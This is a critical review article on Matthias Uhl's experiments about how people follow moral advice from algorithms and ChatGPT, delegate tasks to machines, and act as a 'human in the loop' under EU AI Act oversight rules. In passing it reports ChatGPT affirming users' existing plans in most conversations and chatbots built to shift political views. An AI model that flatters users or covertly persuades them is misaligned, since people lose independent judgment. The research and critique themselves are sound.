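# Matthias Uhl's experimental ethics of artificial intelligence

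## What Uhl studies and how

Matthias Uhl holds the chair of economic and social ethics at the University of Hohenheim in Stuttgart, Germany. He runs experiments on how people behave morally when a machine advises them, acts in their place or shares a decision with them. In a typical study, one group of participants receives a recommendation from an algorithm, another group receives the same recommendation from a person, and Uhl compares what the two groups then do. From such comparisons, he and his co-authors have concluded that the "human in the loop", a person who must approve, correct or make a decision that a machine has helped to prepare, is a weak safeguard against bad decisions by machines. He wrote most of the papers with others, chiefly Sebastian Krügel, who works at Uhl's chair, Andreas Ostermaier of the University of Southern Denmark, and Jan Gogoll, for some years at the Bavarian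 Institute for Digital Transformation in Munich.

Uhl trained as an economist. He wrote his doctoral thesis, four studies of conflict within a single person, at the Max Planck Institute of Economics and Friedrich Schiller University in Jena. He then worked in business ethics at the Technical University of Munich, where he led a junior research group on the ethics of digitization, before taking a professorship in Ingolstadt on the ethics and social effects of AI, according to the University of Siegen's *L2S Talk "Behavioral Ethics of Artificial Intelligence"* (2024). He gave his inaugural lecture at the University of Hohenheim in July 2025, according to the university's *Current affairs* page. In the Siegen talk, he divided his subject into what he calls machine ethics, which covers what lay people think about the use of algorithms, and human-machine ethics, which covers how the use of AI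 affects people's own moral conduct. The claim about the human in the loop depends mostly on human-machine ethics.

### Experimental ethics

Experimental ethics is the empirical study of human moral reasoning. In *Experimental Ethics*, Lütge, Rusch and Uhl (2014) presented it as a branch of experimental philosophy, a movement that studies philosophical questions in the laboratory. They wanted to know how accurately philosophers describe the way people judge acts right or wrong, and how such judgments relate to action. They thought it "plainly mistaken" to tie ethics to one method and accepted many, including philosophical theorizing, deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), surveys, games played for money and archival work. They also held that experimenters should not derive norms directly from facts.

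In a review of *Experimental Ethics*, Alfano (2016) thought it unkind but not inaccurate to call most experimental philosophy "just psychology with worse methods and better theories", though he credited the editors with trying to do better. Much of the early work in the field consisted of questionnaires. Uhl's background in economics gave him another method, games in which participants can gain or lose real money.

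Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) argue that the behavior of students in a laboratory has a bearing on what is right. They do so in *Hiding Behind Machines*, a study of how people punish those who hand a task to a machine. They grant that norms rest on reasons and not on descriptions of behavior, but say that reasons have factual premises. They cite Kant's principle that "ought implies can". Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so facts about what people are able to do limit what a moral theory may require of them. They also cite John Rawls, whose difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only where they benefit the worst off. On their reading, this principle presupposes that people are, on average, averse to risk, and only observation can establish whether they are.

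Neither the experimental evidence nor the appeal to Rawls helps the authors as much as they suppose. An experiment in which most people follow bad advice does not show that they were unable to do better. The people who choose principles of justice in Rawls's thought experiment do not know how risk-averse they are, and he justifies their caution by what is at stake for them, so a finding about how risk-averse people are on average would not obviously refute him. But he does let them know the general facts of economics and psychology, which is all the authors need for their general point.

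The standing objection is that behavior alone cannot show what is right. Participants may go easy on someone whose machine has failed, but that does not mean they should. Feier and colleagues concede that people can punish without any regard for morality and that the experiment does not reveal their participants' motives. They answer that the behavior matters for its consequences. If delegating a task to a machine lowers the punishment for a bad result, then people who expect bad results have a reason to delegate, whatever one thinks of the leniency. They make a similar point about the urge to punish somebody after an accident with a self-driving car. A philosopher who holds that this urge justifies nothing may still need to know when it arises in order to keep it in check.

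This answer is good enough for the question of oversight. The case for a human in the loop has a moral premise, that somebody should stop harmful decisions by machines, and a factual premise, that a person in the loop will stop them. Experiments test only the factual premise. They would be much less useful in a dispute over which decisions are harmful.

### Games for money and invented cases

In an incentivized experiment, participants' choices affect how much real money they or others receive. Suppose Anna and Ben sit at separate computers, and Anna has ten euros to divide between them. A program proposes that she keep nine. She can accept or enter another split, and the experimenter pays them both according to her decision. Other participants in Anna's role divide the ten euros without seeing a proposal. If those who saw the proposal leave less for their partners on average, the program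 has made them greedier.

A vignette study uses a short invented case instead of money. Participants might read that a teacher has noticed a pupil copying one answer in a final exam. Half then read that a program advises the teacher to report the pupil, and the other half that it advises her not to. All participants rate from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to report the pupil. The difference between the two groups' average ratings measures the influence of the program's moral advice, meaning its recommendation about what is right or acceptable.

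Both designs depend on random assignment. If chance alone decides who sees which version, the groups will be alike on average in age, temper and everything else, so a difference in their answers must come from the version or from chance, and statistics can estimate how large a difference chance would produce. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022), in *Zombies in the Loop?*, had their survey software randomly draw a version for each participant. But assignment was only partly random in the last of their three experiments. They ran all the versions with an algorithm first and the versions with a human advisor afterwards, so participants were randomly assigned within each run but not between the runs.

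The team also preregistered these experiments, recording the design and the planned analysis before collecting the data. This stops researchers from trying out analyses until one gives a result, but the plan itself can still be flawed. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl had announced that they would analyze only participants who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice had been, which left 767 of 1,851. These people were presumably more attentive than the average user, and if one version of the text was easier to remember than another, the remaining groups may no longer have been quite alike. Feier and colleagues call their laboratory study rather explorative, and their article mentions no preregistration.

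That study used the strategy method, a technique from experimental economics in which participants respond to every possible outcome in advance and the experimenter applies the response to the one that occurs. Each participant could raise or cut another person's pay by up to four euros in each of four cases, which differed in whether that person had relied on her own work or delegated, and whether she had succeeded or failed. This gave the researchers four answers from every participant, including answers about failures that never happened, so they could compare how the same participant responded to different cases. The method is somewhat unrealistic because participants decide how to respond to a failure before they have lost any money by it. Seeing four cases side by side on one screen may also prompt comparisons that people would not make in life.

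Games played for money show what people do when their choices cost someone something, but they are stylized, and the harm in them amounts to a few euros. Feier and colleagues distinguish internal validity, whether conclusions about behavior in the laboratory are sound, from external validity, whether those conclusions apply outside it. They admit that their result could be an artifact of their task until others find it elsewhere. Vignettes can cover situations that no experimenter could stage, such as a kidney waiting list or a runaway trolley, and they reach large and varied samples cheaply. However, participants only say what they would do, and their answers have no consequences.

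The team's two well-known studies of moral advice paid participants a fixed US$1.25 for about five minutes, whatever they answered. Only in the games did payment depend on participants' choices. It is hard to predict how the absence of stakes affects the results. People with nothing to lose may follow the advice just to finish the questionnaire, and would think harder about a real applicant or patient. Or a real decision might weigh on them so much that they would be glad to share it with an advisor. Paying for correct answers would not help, since the researchers chose the dilemmas because they have no agreed answer, so the decisions themselves would need real consequences.

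Surveys of lay opinion are a step further from conduct. Feier and colleagues call it "insufficient" to rely on them, or on philosophers' armchair arguments, because morally relevant reactions may arise only once people deal with a machine, and may then surprise everybody. The wider program still uses surveys. Krügel and Uhl asked about 11,000 people in several countries how automated vehicles should handle risk, the University of Hohenheim reports. Using both methods is consistent as long as each is applied to the questions it suits. A survey can show which uses of machines the public would accept, but it gives little evidence of how well a person will supervise one.

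### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

When Uhl's group began studying moral advice, psychologists had already described two opposite attitudes to machines. In *Algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people preferred to rely on a human even after seeing an algorithm do better, and that they lost confidence in the algorithm too quickly once it had erred. The title is now the general term for giving a machine less weight, or choosing it less often, than an equally good human. Logg and colleagues (2019) coined the opposite term, algorithm appreciation. In their experiments, people revising their own estimates, on matters from a person's weight to romantic matches, relied more on an algorithm's estimate than on another person's.

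The two results are more compatible than their names suggest. Krügel and colleagues report that Logg's group pointed out that participants in the 2015 experiments also preferred the algorithm's advice until they saw it make mistakes. If seeing mistakes causes the aversion, moral advice should cause less of it, because people seldom agree that moral advice was wrong and no later event proves it wrong. Neither paper tested moral advice, and both predate chatbots that can argue for their recommendations. People may also dislike leaving a moral decision to a machine but still follow its advice when they decide for themselves.

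Aversion and appreciation both describe how people respond to a machine's advice compared with a human's. If advice from a program moves people's answers by ten points and the same advice from a person also moves them by ten, they show neither, although they have followed the machine. Wolff tested advice on nine dilemmas about sacrificing lives and found AI and human advice about equally influential. Such a result doesn't show that human oversight works, because a supervisor who trusts the machine as much as a colleague may still fail to check it.

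### Human oversight in European rules

European policy has called for human oversight of AI since at least April 2019, when an expert group of the European Commission published its ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. Human agency and oversight is one of the guidelines' seven requirements, and ERA Portal Austria's summary, *AI Ethics Guidelines*, lists three ways to meet it. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision, a human on the loop monitors the system while it runs, and a human in command decides whether and when to use it.

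The guidelines were voluntary, but the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which shows the provision as it stood in July 2026, providers must design such systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The aim is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

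So the legislators knew of the weakness that Uhl's team studies. They ask for awareness of it, and whether awareness helps is again an empirical question. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, criticizes the Act for concentrating on the providers of systems and not dealing adequately with design and context as causes of the bias.

As of December 2026 the article does not yet apply. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), it was due to take effect in August 2026 for systems in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and a year later for those in regulated products. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then generally must comply only if their design changes significantly,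 but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Uhl's team presented its doubts about human oversight at a seminar of the Commission's center for behavioral research in September 2023. In that talk, *AI-Powered Moral Advisors*, Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023) quoted the 2019 guidelines on the benefits of oversight and concluded that the human in the loop is "a placebo rather than a panacea". According to their slides, the arrangement makes people feel better about AI, but it is mostly the AI that decides. The claim in the article behind part of the talk is weaker. In *Algorithms as partners in crime*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) warn against counting "too much" on the human as a moral corrective, and lean toward the reverse arrangement, in which the human decides and the machine corrects. A placebo has no active ingredient, so the slogan, taken literally, means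 that decisions turn out no better with the human than without. Establishing that would require comparing the machine's decisions alone with those it reaches under supervision, which an experiment showing that advice sways people does not do.

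## Experiments on moral advice from machines

A person who reviews a machine's recommendations can stop a bad one only if she does not simply adopt it. In three vignette studies published between 2022 and 2025, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested how readily people adopt moral advice. Each study compares people who received opposite recommendations.

### A friend or a stranger

For *Zombies in the Loop?*, Krügel and colleagues recruited 2,017 US residents in March 2021 and assigned each of them one of three roles. A recruiter had to choose between a friend and a stranger she considered more eligible. A health official had to give either a friend or a stranger the next place on a waiting list for kidneys, and a prosecutor had to choose between raiding a friend's firm and a stranger's. An advisor then declared it either acceptable or unacceptable to favor the friend, and participants read that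 nobody would ever learn whether they had followed the advice. They rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that they would decide in favor of the stranger. The analysis covers the 1,593 who answered a comprehension question correctly.

The table lists the five advisors. The shift is how many points the average rating moved toward the friend when the advisor called favoring the friend acceptable. In the last two columns, a rating below 50 counts as choosing the friend.

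| Advisor | Shift (points) | Chose the friend when told it was acceptable | Chose the friend when told it was unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial person | 16.0 | 43% | 23% |
| Algorithm modeled on impartial people | 12.8 | 34% | 20% |
| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 11.0 | 32% | 21% |
| Algorithm modeled on convicted criminals | 17.5 | 36% | 15% |
| Convicted criminal | 1.6 | 27% | 28% |

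Participants ignored the convict's advice but followed the algorithm that imitated convicts about as much as they followed an impartial person. The researchers conclude that people overtrust algorithms, even when information about the training data is missing or damning.

"Zombies" is too strong a word for the participants. In every group most of them chose the stranger, whatever the advice, and the advice never changed the share choosing the friend by more than 21 percentage points. The advice also only said that the recruiter may hire her friend, so hiring the stranger did not go against it.

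The study's most striking result is the contrast between the convict and the algorithm modeled on convicts, but the two were tested in separate runs, and participants were not randomly assigned between them. About 40 percent of those advised by the algorithm were men, against about 63 percent of those advised by the convict. When the researchers adjusted for sex, age and several attitudes, the difference in influence fell only from 15.9 to 14.2 points, so the mix of men and women does not explain it, though something they did not measure might. It is also unclear whether participants were careless. A person can distrust a single convict, who may have his own motives, and still give some weight to a program that distills the judgments of many. The researchers concede that a criminal may know perfectly well what is right.

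Their other main claim is that an algorithm modeled on impartial people has about the same influence as an impartial person. The algorithm's estimated influence is 3.4 points lower, and the published standard error gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 13 points lower to 7 points higher. The sample is too small to distinguish equal influence from a marked aversion to the algorithm.

### ChatGPT and the trolley problem

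In December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Krügel and colleagues asked it in various wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. They kept three answers of each kind and showed one to each of 1,851 US residents, attributing it either to ChatGPT or to "a moral advisor". Participants then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, diverting the trolley to another track would save the five but kill one person. In the bridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path, and most people think pushing him is wrong.

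In the bridge case, 72 percent approved of pushing the stranger if the moral advisor had argued for it, and 17 percent if he had argued against it. When the text named ChatGPT as the source, the figures were 63 and 25 percent. Advice from either source also changed judgments in the switch case.

The paper describes the effect of the two sources as almost the same, but in the bridge case the gap was 55 points for the moral advisor and 38 for ChatGPT. The p-value for this difference is 0.054, so if the source made no difference, chance would produce a disparity at least this large about one time in twenty. The result just misses the conventional threshold for significance, but that is hardly evidence that the two effects are equal.

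These figures come only from the 767 participants who passed the recall questions. Participants answered those questions after reading the advice and making their judgment, according to the questionnaire reprinted in *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), an earlier version of the paper. People who take in advice are more likely to be swayed by it than people who skim past it, so the exclusions probably inflate the effect. If the 59 percent who were excluded had paid no attention to the advice, the 38-point gap would shrink to about 16 points among everyone recruited.

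Eighty percent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without advice, and 67 percent thought that the others would have. The paper concludes that people underestimate how much the advice influences them. The 80 percent alone does not show this, because the 38-point gap between the two groups could arise if only 19 percent of participants, averaged over the groups, changed their judgment, and 20 percent of the whole sample said that they had. The better evidence is that the judgments participants thought they would have made without advice depended on which advice they had received. This was true in both dilemmas and for both sources, and in most cases the effect was about as large as on their real judgments. If participants could tell which of them had been swayed, there would be no such effect.

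### Advice without reasons

ChatGPT's recommendations come with arguments, and these might be what persuades people. To test this, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, took two of the earlier answers and deleted everything but the recommendation. They ran the experiment in May 2023, using only the bridge case, and analyzed responses from 1,269 people who could again identify both the advisor and the advice.

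Advice influenced participants as much without an argument as with one. With an argument, approval rates were 75 or 18 percent for the moral advisor, depending on the direction of the advice, and 70 or 27 percent for ChatGPT. Without an argument, they were 78 or 19 percent for the moral advisor and 77 or 23 percent for ChatGPT. Participants did find advice with an argument more plausible, by about 0.65 points on a scale from 0 to 6.

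The authors explain this by the burden of the dilemma. Both options are bad and choosing between them is distressing, so people take any advice as an easy way out and then look for a justification. Participants who had followed ChatGPT rated its moral authority lower than others rated the moral advisor's. But when the advice included reasons, they rated the same text as more plausible (4.31 against 3.79). The authors argue that these participants made up for the missing authority by persuading themselves that the argument was good.

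This may be right, but the experiment measured neither distress nor relief, and the ratings have a simpler explanation. They come only from people who followed the advice. If ChatGPT has little authority, its followers will tend to be people who found the argument plausible from the start, while a moral advisor's followers will also include people who merely defer to him. The authors reject the idea that people found the argument plausible before following the advice, because chance would have had to put the more easily convinced people in the ChatGPT group. But the ratings could differ without such an imbalance, since followers are not a random part of their group. The deleted arguments may also have contained little that was new, because anyone who reads that pushing one man would save five can work out the case for pushing him.

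### Studies with a baseline

These three studies show that advice matters, but because no participant judged a dilemma without it, they don't show whether both recommendations influenced people or only one did.

In a study in Japan, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) included the missing comparison group, 111 people who received no advice. Of these, 50.5 percent approved of the sacrifice in the switch case and 22.5 percent in the bridge case. Ikeda then gave 1,814 other people advice from ChatGPT or an expert on one of four tasks. Advice for and against the sacrifice influenced people's judgments in the switch case, regardless of its source, but neither recommendation had a significant effect in the bridge case.

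So the strongest result of the American study did not replicate. The people without advice were a separate sample, questioned some weeks earlier, but this cannot explain why those advised for and against pushing the stranger gave similar answers. With more than a hundred people in each group, Ikeda would almost certainly have detected a gap of 38 points. Ikeda suggests that logical advice may not affect judgments driven by negative emotion, and that Japanese participants may be especially resistant in such cases. The difference in exclusions may also matter, since Ikeda kept all participants, including those who had barely noticed the advice.

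In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), Leib, Köbis and colleagues asked 1,817 participants to roll a die in private and report the result. Participants knew that the experimenters would pay a tenth of them, and that higher reports would earn more, up to £3. Honest reports would average 3.5. Without advice the average was 3.98, so some people lied. The average was 4.59 among participants who read a language model's text encouraging dishonesty, and 4.58 among those who read a similar text by a human. Advice to be honest had no effect, whether it came from a human or the model.

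This supports Krügel and colleagues' findings that machine advice influences conduct, and does so about as much as human advice. It fits less well with their idea that people follow advice to be relieved of a decision. If that were the only reason, advice to be honest should have worked too. Leib and colleagues think that people use advice to justify doing what pays, and participants who had read advice to be dishonest did find lying easier to justify. This possibility is more worrying for oversight, because supervisors would then be least effective when the machine recommends what suits them.

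Conversation with a chatbot may work differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues let participants divide a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant and some decided without advice. Participants rated ChatGPT as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but the differences in average donations were not significant. Participants gave an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice.

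This does not refute the vignette studies, because nobody told the advisors to give opposing advice. When they suggested a sum, ChatGPT and the human advisors both named about £36 on average. ChatGPT also affirmed the participant's plan in 87 percent of the conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisors. The vignette studies assign advice at random, whereas a real chatbot often endorses what its user already has in mind, which leaves less room for its advice to change the user's decision.

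### Distrust and disclosure

People say that they do not want moral advice from machines. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies with 2,604 participants, in which Simon Myers and Jim Everett found that people trusted artificial moral advisors less than human ones, even when both gave the same advice. Participants trusted both kinds of advisor less when the advice was utilitarian, meaning that it accepted harm to some for the greater good. Even those who agreed with the machine's decision expected to disagree with the machine more often than with a human in future.

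The aversion weakens once people see the advice. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used dilemmas that readers had sent to the ethics column of the New York Times. Participants who saw only the dilemma preferred an AI to a human expert in 27.4 percent of cases. Others read GPT-4's answer beside the columnist's and preferred GPT-4's in 46.8 percent of cases when the answers were labeled, and in 53.7 percent when they were not. The rise from 27.4 to 46.8 percent is hard to interpret because the question changed from whose advice participants would like to which answer was more useful. Only the labels differed between the last two conditions, and disclosing the source lowered the preference for GPT-4's answer by about seven percentage points.

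*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study by Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), found both distrust of a robot's moral advice and influence from it among the same people. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked on command exercises with either a robot or a human assistant. They then faced a wartime choice with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. They answered once, heard the assistant recommend the option with the fewest total deaths, and answered again. About 49 percent of those with the robot changed their answer, as did about 48 percent of those with the human. Yet several cadets with the robot objected to it as a moral advisor, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." The groups were too small to rule out a sizable difference between the advisors. There was also no group that answered twice without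 advice, so some of the changes may be second thoughts. Unlike the vignette studies, however, this study recorded each person's own judgment before the advice came.

Many people seem to distrust machine advice in principle but are still swayed by it when they receive it. The evidence for this comes mostly from separate studies with different participants. Myers and Everett measured trust, and Meincke and colleagues measured preferences between answers, so neither study shows that the people who distrust the advice are the ones swayed by it. Ikeda comes closest to testing this directly on a larger scale. Participants who trusted AI more were no more likely to say that its advice had changed their answer, but those who generally doubted their own decisions were more likely to say so.

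If distrust offers so little protection, labeling the advisor as a machine will not offer much either. The ChatGPT experiments do not test disclosure very well, because they compare ChatGPT with a "moral advisor", a title that itself gives the advice some weight. Leib and colleagues used a better design, telling some participants whether a person or an AI had written the advice and others that either was equally likely. Dishonest advice from the AI raised reports by about the same amount in both groups.

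Disclosure may still slightly reduce the machine's influence in some settings, though it did not come close to removing it in any of these experiments. In the 2025 follow-up, reasoned advice again produced a smaller gap under ChatGPT's name than under the moral advisor's, 43 points against 57. A rough calculation from the published percentages and group sizes puts this difference at about twice its standard error, so the nearly significant difference in the earlier study may not have been due to chance. For advice without reasons, the difference was only 5 points.

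### What chatbots now advise

Krügel and colleagues called ChatGPT's advice random because it contradicted itself in December 2022, but later models behave differently. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) put each dilemma 1,000 times to two OpenAI models from 2024 and required a yes or no answer. GPT-4o was still divided on the switch case: 41.5 percent of its answers were yes, 30.7 percent were no, and the rest were mostly evasive. The reasoning model o1-mini answered yes 99.2 percent of the time. On the bridge case, GPT-4o never recommended pushing the man, while o1-mini recommended it in 40.1 percent of its answers and refused to reply in a third.

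It is doubtful how much of this reflects a stable moral stance. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated the exercise with four wordings. GPT-4o mostly avoided answering the switch case in the original wording but almost always favored pulling the lever in two others. For the bridge case, o3-mini recommended the push in 2 percent of its answers to the original prompt and in 71 percent when the prompt described the situation. In examples printed in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), three newer models from different companies, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1, all call pulling the lever in the switch case permissible, with the highest possible confidence.

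Contradictory advice pushes users in both directions, so its effects partly cancel out over many users, whereas uniform advice pushes everybody the same way. The effect can also last. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss twenty dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either from strict moral rules or from the best overall consequences. Participants moved toward their chatbot's theory, and two weeks later the difference between the groups was still more than half its initial size. A smaller experiment, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), included conversations with a neutral chatbot, which had no effect.

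### Digital and ethical literacy

In all three papers, Krügel and colleagues recommend digital literacy, meaning an understanding of how such systems work and where they fail. In the 2025 paper they add ethical literacy, because people without firm convictions are easy to sway. They tested neither, and their results give some reason for doubt. Participants who learned that an algorithm imitated convicts had just the sort of information a digitally literate user would look for, and they followed its advice anyway. If a human advisor's unsupported advice works as well as a chatbot's, knowing more about chatbots does not address why people follow the advice.

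Other research on AI literacy has had mixed results. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to a chatbot meant to change their political views. A brief warning that such systems can be set up to persuade, and may present facts selectively, cut the change in belief by 48 percent. This is a large effect for a few sentences, but such a warning may help less against a chatbot that seems to have no agenda. Longer training does not necessarily work better. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who played the part of a language model in training scored higher on AI literacy overall, but not on the questions about recognizing AI persuasion and its influence. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a literacy lesson improved how students managed their use of a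 chatbot in a science task, but it also cites a 2025 experiment in which a short lesson did not reduce reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

There is hardly any evidence for ethical literacy. Ikeda found that people who doubt their own decisions were more easily swayed by machines, which fits the idea that firm convictions protect against such influence, but these people were also more easily swayed by human experts. Firm convictions also have a drawback, since a supervisor whom no argument can move will reject the machine's advice even when it is right.

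Krügel and colleagues' one concrete suggestion is that users ask the chatbot for opposing arguments. The study of the cadets came close to testing this. After the first round, the assistant switched to recommending that civilians be protected, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again. Sixteen of them returned to their original answer. Hearing both sides may have led them back to their own judgment, or they may have followed whichever advice came last. The study does not show which, because every cadet heard the two recommendations in the same order.

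## Experiments with money on delegation, blame and correction

In the studies of advice, participants made the final decision themselves. But people also hand whole tasks to machines, and someone else may bear the loss if the machine fails. Uhl and his co-authors ran incentivized experiments on whether people delegate such tasks and how others treat those who delegated when the result is bad. They also tested what people do when a machine's unfair decision earns them money.

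### A reluctance without a known cause

In *Rage against the machine*, Gogoll and Uhl (2018) examined whether people would let a machine do a task that affects a third party's earnings. Participants could give the task to another person or to an algorithm that behaved exactly as people had in an earlier round. Only 26.5 percent chose the algorithm, according to figures from an early version of the study that Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) report in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*. Impartial observers, who could then reward or punish the participants, gave more to those who had chosen a person, whether the outcome was good or bad.

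Gogoll and Uhl tested whether the pattern arose because participants mistakenly expected the algorithm to do worse. They measured participants' trust in the machine and its perceived utility, which is roughly how much more reliable someone thinks the machine is than a human. Neither measure accounted for the pattern, nor did the other explanations they tested in a survey after the experiment. They conclude that they may have found "an aversion per se" to machines in moral matters.

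This argument by elimination depends on which explanations the researchers considered and how well they measured them. Trust is hard to measure, and a crude measure can miss its effect. The task also matters, and descriptions of it differ. Kirchkamp and Strobel describe a decision in a trust game, in which one player sends money to another and hopes to get some back, while Feier and colleagues say the task was purely mathematical. It would be surprising if people were reluctant to let a computer do sums on someone else's behalf. The reluctance is easier to understand if the algorithm had to decide how far to trust a stranger, and it may then have little to do with morality.

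### Paying for a bad result

Feier and colleagues suspected that blame was the missing cause. Others might think it careless to give a machine a task on which someone's money depends, or they might excuse the delegator because a machine's failure seems further outside her control than a person's. The researchers tested this in 2019 with 149 participants, aged 23 on average, in a laboratory at a German university.

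Each participant first had five minutes to solve ten visual puzzles, each of which required completing a sequence of patterns by choosing one of four options. The researchers avoided arithmetic because people expect a computer to get it right. Participants learned only afterwards whether they could delegate to another participant or to an algorithm. They saw a chart of how often their potential delegates made mistakes. The researchers had programmed the algorithm to do as well as the people in the room. Each participant then chose whether her own answers or her delegate's should count.

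The computer drew one of the ten answers at random, and if it was correct, a third participant received extra money. The delegator did not share in this gain or loss, but the third participant could raise or cut the delegator's pay by up to 40 units, or four euros, under the strategy method. At the end, participants could earn five euros by correctly guessing how many mistakes they had made, and they chose between lotteries used to measure their attitude to risk.

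The table gives the average change in pay, in units of ten cents. The p-values compare own work with delegation among the same participants.

| Result | Available delegate | Own work | Delegated | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Human | 20.28 | 20.94 | 0.720 |
| Success | Machine | 23.78 | 27.00 | 0.106 |
| Failure | Human | 7.29 | 8.26 | 0.559 |
| Failure | Machine | 8.53 | 12.96 | 0.041 |

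Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment for a failure by delegating to a machine, but not by delegating to another person. "Punishment" is misleading, because even after a failure, participants on average rewarded the person responsible. They expressed blame only by giving less, with an average of 85 cents for someone who had failed by her own work and 1.30 euros for someone whose machine had failed. These rewards cost participants none of their own earnings. The answers varied widely, however, and some participants presumably did deduct money.

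The conclusion depends on a comparison of two gaps, 4.43 units with a machine and 0.97 with a human. Only the first is statistically significant, but that does not establish that the two gaps differ, and the article reports no direct test. The difference between them is about 3.5 units, or 35 cents, and a rough calculation from the published p-values gives it a standard error of about 2.7. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a gap of five units within a group, and comparing gaps between groups takes many more people. It is also uncertain whether the leniency is specific to failure, because participants also gave 3.22 units more after a success to those who had used the machine than to those who had relied on their own work.

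The observers in the 2018 experiment showed the opposite tendency, rewarding delegation to a machine less than delegation to a human. They were judging someone who had chosen a machine over a human, whereas Feier's participants compared the machine only with the delegator's own work. Feier's participants, unlike the observers, also had their own money at stake.

### The retribution gap

Feier and colleagues relate their result to what the philosopher John Danaher calls the retribution gap. Danaher argues that people who see harm look for a culprit to punish, and may not find a suitable one when a robot did the harm. They might then turn on a scapegoat or lose respect for the law. Feier and colleagues mention Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving car killed in Arizona in 2018. People there later attacked self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with the accident.

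Feier and colleagues interpret the experiment as confirming that people want corrective justice and reallocate punishment when a machine has done harm. The data better fit a simpler account, that participants punished less when a machine failed. They gave a delegator somewhat more money if her machine had failed, and they could not have reallocated punishment because the game offered nobody else to punish. A retribution gap exists only if the urge to punish persists after its target has disappeared. The experiment did not measure anger, and the payments suggest, if anything, that the urge became weaker. A weaker urge would create a different problem, because a company whose algorithm harms customers might face too little resentment to make it careful. Feier and colleagues recommend liability rules that hold companies and individuals responsible for what their machines do, and such rules would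 help whether the urge persists or weakens.

Their article also cites work that suggests the opposite. Madeleine Elish, a researcher on technology and society, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for human operators who take the blame for accidents they could hardly have prevented. The experiment does not directly test such cases, because its delegators chose freely whether to use the machine and then had no further part in the task.

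### Who delegates to machines

Feier's participants showed little sign of delegating in the hope of leniency. Of those who could delegate to a machine, 41 of 73 (56 percent) did so, compared with 35 of 76 (46 percent) of those who could delegate to a human, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.28). Participants' confidence in their own work mattered more, as each additional mistake they thought they had made raised the odds of delegating by about half. They seem mostly to have wanted the third person to get the money.

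These rates are hard to reconcile with the strong aversion that Gogoll and Uhl had reported. *Trusting machines with morality*, a much larger study by Hüholt and Szech (2026) of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, also found more delegation to machines. In two experiments, 5,639 participants chose whether a donation would buy a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A for seven children, and the researchers carried out one in ten of the choices. Participants could decide themselves or delegate the choice, some to an AI and others to another participant.

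| Experiment | Options | Delegated to the machine | Delegated to a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gogoll and Uhl | Machine or human | 27% | 73% |
| Feier and colleagues | Own work or one delegate | 56% | 46% |
| Hüholt and Szech, students | Own decision or one delegate | 17% | 7% |
| Hüholt and Szech, US and German public | Own decision or one delegate | 28% | 18% |

In each of the last three rows, the share of participants delegating to the machine is about ten percentage points higher than the share delegating to a person. Feier's difference agrees with the Karlsruhe results and was probably not significant because the sample was small. In the 2018 experiment, the two percentages add up to 100 because everybody delegated and chose only between a person and a machine. Choosing the machine therefore meant rejecting a person who would do equally well. When only a person or only a machine is on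 offer, participants decide whether to keep the task, and they may think it worse to burden a stranger with it than a program. Hüholt and Szech told participants that delegating would simply apply a choice the other person had made, but some may have felt that if a human was to decide, they should do it themselves. The tasks also differed, and chatbots have become familiar since 2018, so only an experiment that offered the same task in both ways could show whether the type of choice explains the different results.

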